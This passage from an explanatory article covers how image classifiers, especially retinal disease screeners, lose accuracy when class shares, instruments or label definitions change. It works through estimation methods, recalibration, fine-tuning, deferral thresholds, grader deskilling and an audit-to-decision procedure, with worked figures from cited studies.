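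The decision should also depend on how much harm each kind of error does, not only on which class is more likely. If missing a disease does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, a clinic should refer everyone whose corrected chance of disease is above 1/(1 + 19) = 5%. A patient with a corrected chance of 31% therefore needs a referral, even though they are more likely to be healthy.

### Estimating the new shares without labels

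The new shares are usually unknown. A project can estimate them with the adjusted count, or with a procedure that Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) described in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. It is a case of expectation-maximisation, a general method that alternates between guessing the missing labels and updating the estimates that depend on them:

1. Start with the class shares in the training set.
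2. Correct the network's probabilities for every new item, using the current shares.
3. Average the corrected probabilities over all the items. These averages are the new shares.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the shares stop changing.

Suppose a network trained on an even mix gives 30% of the new items a probability of 0.8 and the rest a probability of 0.2. The average is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38%. Correcting the outputs for a share of 38% lowers them to 0.71 and 0.13, which average 31%. Repeating the correction with each new average gives 26%, then 23%, and the estimate settles at 16.7%. The adjusted count gives the same answer here: (0.30 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 16.7%.

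Saerens and his co-authors tested the procedure on artificial data, with a network of ten hidden units trained on 500 examples of each of two classes. When the true share of one class fell to 10%, the procedure estimated 14.7%, and a method based on the network's error rates estimated 18.1%. Correcting the network's outputs with the 14.7% estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% that the true share would have given. The error-rate method may have done worse because it used error rates from the training set, which are usually lower than those on new data.

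Saerens and colleagues also give a test of whether the shares have changed, which compares how well the old and new shares explain the outputs. In ten runs, the test was significant every time the shares had changed and never when they had not.

Both the estimate and the test assume that items within each class look the same as before. If a new camera lowered all the outputs for diseased eyes, the change would look like a fall in disease. The procedure would then reduce the probabilities further, and the network would miss even more patients.

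The procedure also needs well-calibrated probabilities. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) reports that the procedure beat the leading alternatives of the time when the probabilities were first calibrated with a method that includes a separate adjustment for each class.

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) improved on this result. Its method first counts the predicted classes among the items the network is most confident about. It then goes through the remaining items in order of decreasing confidence, corrects each prediction using the class shares counted so far, and adds the most likely class to the count. On a standard set of small photographs with ten classes, this cut the mean squared error of the estimated share ratios by about a third when the shares were extremely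 uneven, and by about 70% when they had changed only slightly. These figures are for the calibration with an adjustment for each class and 2,500 validation images. Without any calibration, a method based on error rates did better than both when the shares were extremely uneven.

The new method needs a network that is confident and right about most items. In the example with outputs of 0.8 and 0.2, the method would count every item with 0.8 as positive and report a share of 30%, although the true share is 16.7%. Zhang and colleagues tested it only on those photographs and on handwritten digits, which networks classify very accurately. Diseases with unclear boundaries would be a harder test.

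Better estimates of the class shares did not reliably improve classification, either. When Zhang's team corrected the outputs for extremely uneven shares, accuracy rose slightly, but average sensitivity across the classes fell much more because the network rarely chose the rare classes. With milder shifts, accuracy hardly changed. The correction is therefore most useful for projects that need trustworthy probabilities or totals. A project that looks for rare cases should set its threshold according to how serious it would be to miss one.

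### Standardising images from a new instrument

If a new instrument changes the images, the cheapest repair is to make them look like the old ones before the network receives them. A simple version adjusts the brightness of each colour:

new value = (value − new mean)/(new spread) × old spread + old mean

Suppose red values averaged 150 in the training images, with a standard deviation of 20, and the new camera gives an average of 180 and a standard deviation of 30. A red value of 210 then becomes (210 − 180)/30 × 20 + 150 = 170.

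The mean can be taken over each image or over all the images a camera takes. Using each image's own mean also removes differences between patients. A cataract, for example, makes a retinal photograph dull and low in contrast, so standardising each photograph separately could hide it. A mean over all the camera's images keeps such differences but is misleading if the new clinic has many more cataract patients than the old one.

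Before adding a correction, a team should check that the new images are processed in the same way as the training images. Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*. They trained a network on 2,930 retinal photographs from APTOS, a public collection, and tested it on 1,744 from another, Messidor-2. They scored it with a weighted kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of the difference between the two grades.

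The kappa was 0.873 on APTOS. On Messidor-2 it was 0.455 when the new images went through the same contrast enhancement as the training images, and 0.326 without it. Accidentally swapping the red and blue values, which is easy because some software stores them in the opposite order, would have lowered it to 0.074. A technician can find such faults without expert labels by running a few stored images through the whole system and checking that the outputs are the same as before.

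### A network that found no retinopathy

Abinash and Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification*, report a more severe failure. They trained a network on 4,217 retinal photographs to distinguish diabetic retinopathy, cataract, glaucoma and healthy eyes. In cross-validation, it classified 93.7% of the images correctly. They then tested it on 3,907 photographs from other collections, including 457 from Messidor-2 that showed moderate or worse retinopathy. It recognised none of the 457, and the highest probability of retinopathy it assigned to any of them was 17%.

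The researchers then applied colour constancy, which estimates and removes an image's overall tint, and averaged the network's outputs over six altered views of each image. With both changes, the network found 39.6% of the retinopathy cases and raised almost no false alarms. They attribute the original failure to a difference in colour and to milder disease in the new images.

The published figures do not support crediting colour correction with much of the recovery. Adding colour correction to the averaging raised overall accuracy from 87.25% to 87.41%, a net gain of about six images. Correctly identifying 39.6% of the retinopathy cases instead of none means 181 more correct answers, which should have added 4.6 points to overall accuracy unless the correction caused nearly as many new errors elsewhere. Macro-F1 should have risen by about 0.14 but rose by only 0.004. Most of the recovery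 therefore seems to have happened without colour correction, and the article does not explain how averaging could have achieved it.

The study has other weaknesses:

- The researchers chose the colour correction after seeing the failure, so the same images cannot give a fair test of it. They acknowledge this and call the result exploratory.
- They applied it only to the outside images, because it slightly lowered accuracy on the original ones.
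- The outside images of the other three classes came from a collection that had apparently also contributed to the training set, so they may not be a real external test.
- Even after the changes, the network missed three in five of the patients with retinopathy.

The internal result is also suspect. On one internal test, the network identified all 165 photographs with retinopathy and had no false positives among the other 468, which is closer agreement than graders usually reach with each other. The training images came from several sources. If most of the retinopathy photographs shared a source, the network could have learned to recognise that source instead of the disease, which would also explain why it found no retinopathy in photographs from elsewhere. Colour correction would not reliably fix a network that relied on this shortcut.

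### Setting new thresholds

If a network's outputs have shifted but it still ranks items well, a project can keep the network and set new thresholds using labels from the new setting. Boumeshed's team tested the limits of this approach on Messidor-2, where their network called 86% of the photographs healthy, although only 58% were. It found 35% of the referable cases, compared with 93% on APTOS. The best threshold for referral had dropped from 0.187 to 0.007, so many of the diseased eyes still scored higher than the healthy ones but far below the old threshold.

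Fitting the thresholds to labels from Messidor-2 raised sensitivity from 35.0% to 67.6% but lowered specificity from 96.6% to 77.7%. The weighted kappa rose from 0.455 to 0.583, recovering about a third of the loss. New thresholds could not recover the rest because the ranking had become worse, with an AUC of 0.795 instead of 0.984.

Boumeshed and colleagues say that a few hundred local labels could achieve roughly this. Their cross-validation fitted the thresholds on about 1,400 labelled images at a time, so a few hundred might do slightly worse. But fitting four thresholds takes far fewer labels than retraining a network, and the result would probably be similar.

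### Making a network less dependent on the setting

If the mix of inputs has changed, or the items look different in ways that simple standardisation cannot remove, the network may have to change. Four methods use existing labels from other settings and few or no labels from the new one.

**Reweighting** the training examples can help a small model, but Zhang and colleagues note that the effect fades as the training of a deep network continues. A network with enough parameters can eventually fit every training example, even those given little weight, which leaves no training errors for reweighting to shift from some examples to others.

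**Training on many sites** shows the network more of the variation it will encounter. A feature that predicts the label at only one of ten hospitals helps less in training than one that predicts it at all ten. Disease rates have to be similar across sites, or the site becomes a shortcut, as it did with the pneumonia X-rays from two hospitals. Weighting or sampling can even out the rates.

**Domain-adversarial training** adds a second small network that tries to tell from the features which site an item came from. The main network learns to do two things at once, which are to predict the expert's label and to make the second network fail. The training minimises

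(error on the labels) − λ × (error of the site classifier)

over the weights that produce the features, while the site classifier learns to reduce its own error. A larger λ removes more information about the site. It can also remove information about the disease, especially if the disease is more common at one site than at another.

**Test-time adaptation** adjusts the network on unlabelled items while it is in use. One version recalculates the averages and spreads that the network uses to rescale its internal features. Another changes a small number of weights to make the outputs more confident. The recalculated averages can be wrong when a batch contains mostly one class, and greater confidence does not help if the answers are wrong. The network also keeps changing, so an audit result may no longer apply a month later.

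Special training methods looked less promising once they were compared fairly. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested a range of them on seven collections of images. They trained on some settings, tested on one they had left out, and tuned every method with the same care. None beat ordinary training on the pooled data by more than about one percentage point on average. Some earlier gains had probably come from tuning the new method more carefully than the old one it was compared with.

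In the 2026 pathology study, further training to make pretrained networks depend less on stain and scanner also raised scores only slightly. However, large networks with broad pretraining seem to lose less accuracy when the data change, as D'Amour's team found with pixelated photographs.

Pretraining does not guarantee that a network will stay accurate after a shift. The networks in both retinal studies of 2026 were pretrained on everyday photographs, and both lost most of their ability to find retinopathy in Messidor-2. They were small by current standards, so a larger network or one pretrained on retinal images might have done better. A sensible first choice is therefore a broadly pretrained network, trained in the ordinary way on data from as many sites as possible. A more complicated method is worth adopting only if it does better on data from a site that neither has used.

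### What 50, 200 or 1,000 local labels can do

Fine-tuning on labels from the new setting can repair a change that no unlabelled method can identify. How much it can repair depends largely on how many examples of each class the labels include. At a clinic with the same mix of grades as Messidor-2, random samples would contain about these numbers:

| Labels | Healthy | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Proliferative |
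|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 200 | 117 | 31 | 40 | 9 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 583 | 155 | 199 | 43 | 20 |

With 50 labels, there is a 36% chance that the sample contains no proliferative cases. Such a sample can reveal a gross failure and help to set one threshold for referral, but a network fine-tuned on it could easily learn the peculiarities of one or two patients. 200 labels are enough to set several thresholds or train a small classifier on frozen features. Fine-tuning the network becomes more reasonable with 1,000 labels, although 20 proliferative cases are still few, and experts may need to look for more. With fewer labels, a classifier on frozen features may do about as well as fine-tuning, as it did with the Euclid galaxies.

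Fine-tuning can also make a network worse in settings where it used to work. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared full fine-tuning with training only a linear classifier on frozen features, across ten datasets. Fine-tuning was about 2 percentage points more accurate on items like those used for training, but about 7 points less accurate on items from other settings. They argue that fine-tuning changes the features of items like the training examples more than those of other items, so the new output layer fits the other items poorly.

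Fine-tuning a shared network for one clinic can lower its accuracy at the others, so a hospital group that does this should test the network again on old data from those clinics. To limit the loss, the group can mix old labelled examples into the training or keep a separate version for each clinic. Separate versions avoid the loss, but each needs its own audits.

### New definitions need new labels

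After a pure concept shift, unlabelled items offer no difference to adapt to, so someone has to supply the new rule or new labels.

Some changes in definition do not require retraining. If a screening programme stops referring mild retinopathy, for example, it can apply the new rule to the output of a network that predicts all five grades. It cannot do this with a network that predicts only "refer" or "do not refer", because that output does not separate mild retinopathy from more severe grades. Projects should therefore store the most detailed labels that experts can give reliably, along with the version of the definition the experts used.

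If the new rule depends on something nobody recorded, experts have to look at the images again. They can relabel old images instead of collecting new ones, starting with the cases that the change is likely to affect. If a new definition concerns only borderline X-rays, for example, relabelling clear cases adds little. The test set should still include a random sample, because a change meant for borderline cases can affect others too.

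### When a deferral rule goes stale

Deferral should limit the damage from a shift, since a network passes more items to experts when it is less confident. But a threshold chosen on old data does not guarantee accuracy on the items the network still classifies itself.

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, tested this with networks that sort written requests to a digital assistant by what the user wants. Some requests fit none of the known classes, and the network should leave those to a person. The researchers set confidence thresholds so that at least 90% of the accepted answers would be correct, then raised the share of these outside requests to 30%. They used five trained networks, with 30 repetitions for each. In the table, precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and coverage is the share of requests that the network answers itself.

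| Rule, with 30% outside requests | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Old threshold | 0.753 | |
| New threshold, true class shares known | 0.935 | 0.455 |
| New threshold, class shares estimated | 0.867 | 0.687 |

A quarter of the answers that the old rule accepted were wrong. Exact reweighting, which used the true new shares to reset the threshold, restored the precision, but people then had to handle more than half of the requests. With estimated shares, the network missed the 90% target. It would answer about 230 more of every 1,000 requests than with exact reweighting, but roughly a quarter of those extra answers would be wrong. A real project has only estimated shares, so it should not count on the results of exact reweighting.

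Priye and colleagues also simulated a shift in which the requests stayed the same but some confident, correct answers became wrong, as they would if a definition changed. Reweighting cannot help with this kind of shift. When the change affected 5% of such answers, new labels restored precision to 0.913, at a coverage of 0.517. At 10%, no threshold met the target with enough certainty, so the system left every request to people. A monitor that checked labels on 5% of requests detected a smaller change of 2.5% in only about 11% of cases within 2,000 checks.

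These were controlled simulations on text, and a network for images would give different numbers. The number of labels needed to confirm a new threshold depends less on the field. If the true error among accepted items is 5% and the limit is 10%, a project needs 179 labelled items above the threshold for an 80% chance of confirming at 95% confidence that the network meets the limit. If the network accepts half of all items, experts have to label about 360 to get that many. Confirming the same limit separately for each of 50 groups takes 450 accepted items per group, or 13,407 per group if the true error is 9%, because an error rate close to the limit is harder to distinguish from it.

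### Whether experts can still take the work back

Deferring more images to experts, or stopping the network, assumes that experts can still classify the images well. That skill depends on practice, and automation takes most of the practice away.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in the bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced a program that marks suspicious growths on the screen. They compared examinations done without the program before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these patients before and 22.4% after.

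The 19 doctors were very experienced, so inexperience does not explain the drop. But the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without the program, so different patients or a heavier workload could account for some of the difference. The doctors also still did the examinations themselves. People who stop classifying altogether might lose more skill, or lose it in other ways, and this study cannot show how much.

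A decline in graders' skill also weakens the audits. If graders begin to miss small haemorrhages that the network also misses, their agreement with the network rises while both become less accurate.

Audits can give graders some of the practice they are missing, if they label the images before seeing the network's answers. The 1,540 photographs in a year of quarterly audits come to about seven a week for each of four graders. About 1% of visits in the London study showed proliferative disease, and at that rate each grader would see only about four such cases a year. A clinic should add stored, reliably graded photographs of rare and serious cases, and tell graders how they did. It should exclude the added photographs when estimating the network's accuracy.

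Graders get poor practice from deferred images alone, because these are mostly difficult or blurred. A grader who sees nothing else may lose a sense of what an ordinary healthy eye looks like. New graders start without that sense, so they should learn on the full range of images before grading those the network could not classify.

### From the audit result to a decision

The clinic should set its limits before the audit, including a minimum sensitivity for serious disease as well as a minimum accuracy. It can then go through the following steps:

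1. **Keep the network** if the audit meets every limit, allowing for the margin of error.
2. **Protect patients first** if it does not. Send all the images, or at least the affected group, to graders while someone looks for the cause.
3. **Check the processing** by running stored images through the system. If the outputs differ from the old ones, repair the fault and audit again.
4. **Check the definition** by having graders relabel old images without seeing the old labels. If the labels have changed systematically, settle on one definition, relabel and retrain.
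5. **Recalibrate** if the items still rank about as well as before. Correct the probabilities if only the class shares have changed, and otherwise set new thresholds.
6. **Retrain or fine-tune** if the ranking has become worse but graders can still classify the images reliably.
7. **Defer more** if new labels show that the network's confident answers still meet the limits. This can also serve as a temporary measure during retraining.
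8. **Return the task to experts** if no repair meets the limits, or if maintaining the network takes more expert time than it saves.

On Messidor-2, the network found only 22% of the referable cases without the contrast enhancement, so a clinic would have to stop relying on it at once. Restoring that step would raise sensitivity to 35%, which is still far too low. New thresholds would then raise sensitivity to 67.6% but lower specificity to 77.7%. Of every 1,000 photographs, about 262 would show referable disease, and the network would miss 85 of them. Those 85 would make up about one in eight of the 658 photographs it cleared. With an AUC of 0.795, no threshold would give both few missed cases and few false alarms. Graders should therefore grade all the photographs until a retrained network passes a new audit.

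For the comparison in the last step, suppose a clinic takes 20,000 photographs a year, and after a shift the network can safely handle only 20% of them. The network saves graders 4,000 labels, but audits require 1,540 and retraining another 1,000, so the net saving is 1,460 labels a year. At a clinic with 5,000 photographs, the same network would save 1,000 labels and require 2,540. Unless that clinic can share the audits and retraining with others, its graders would have less work without the network.
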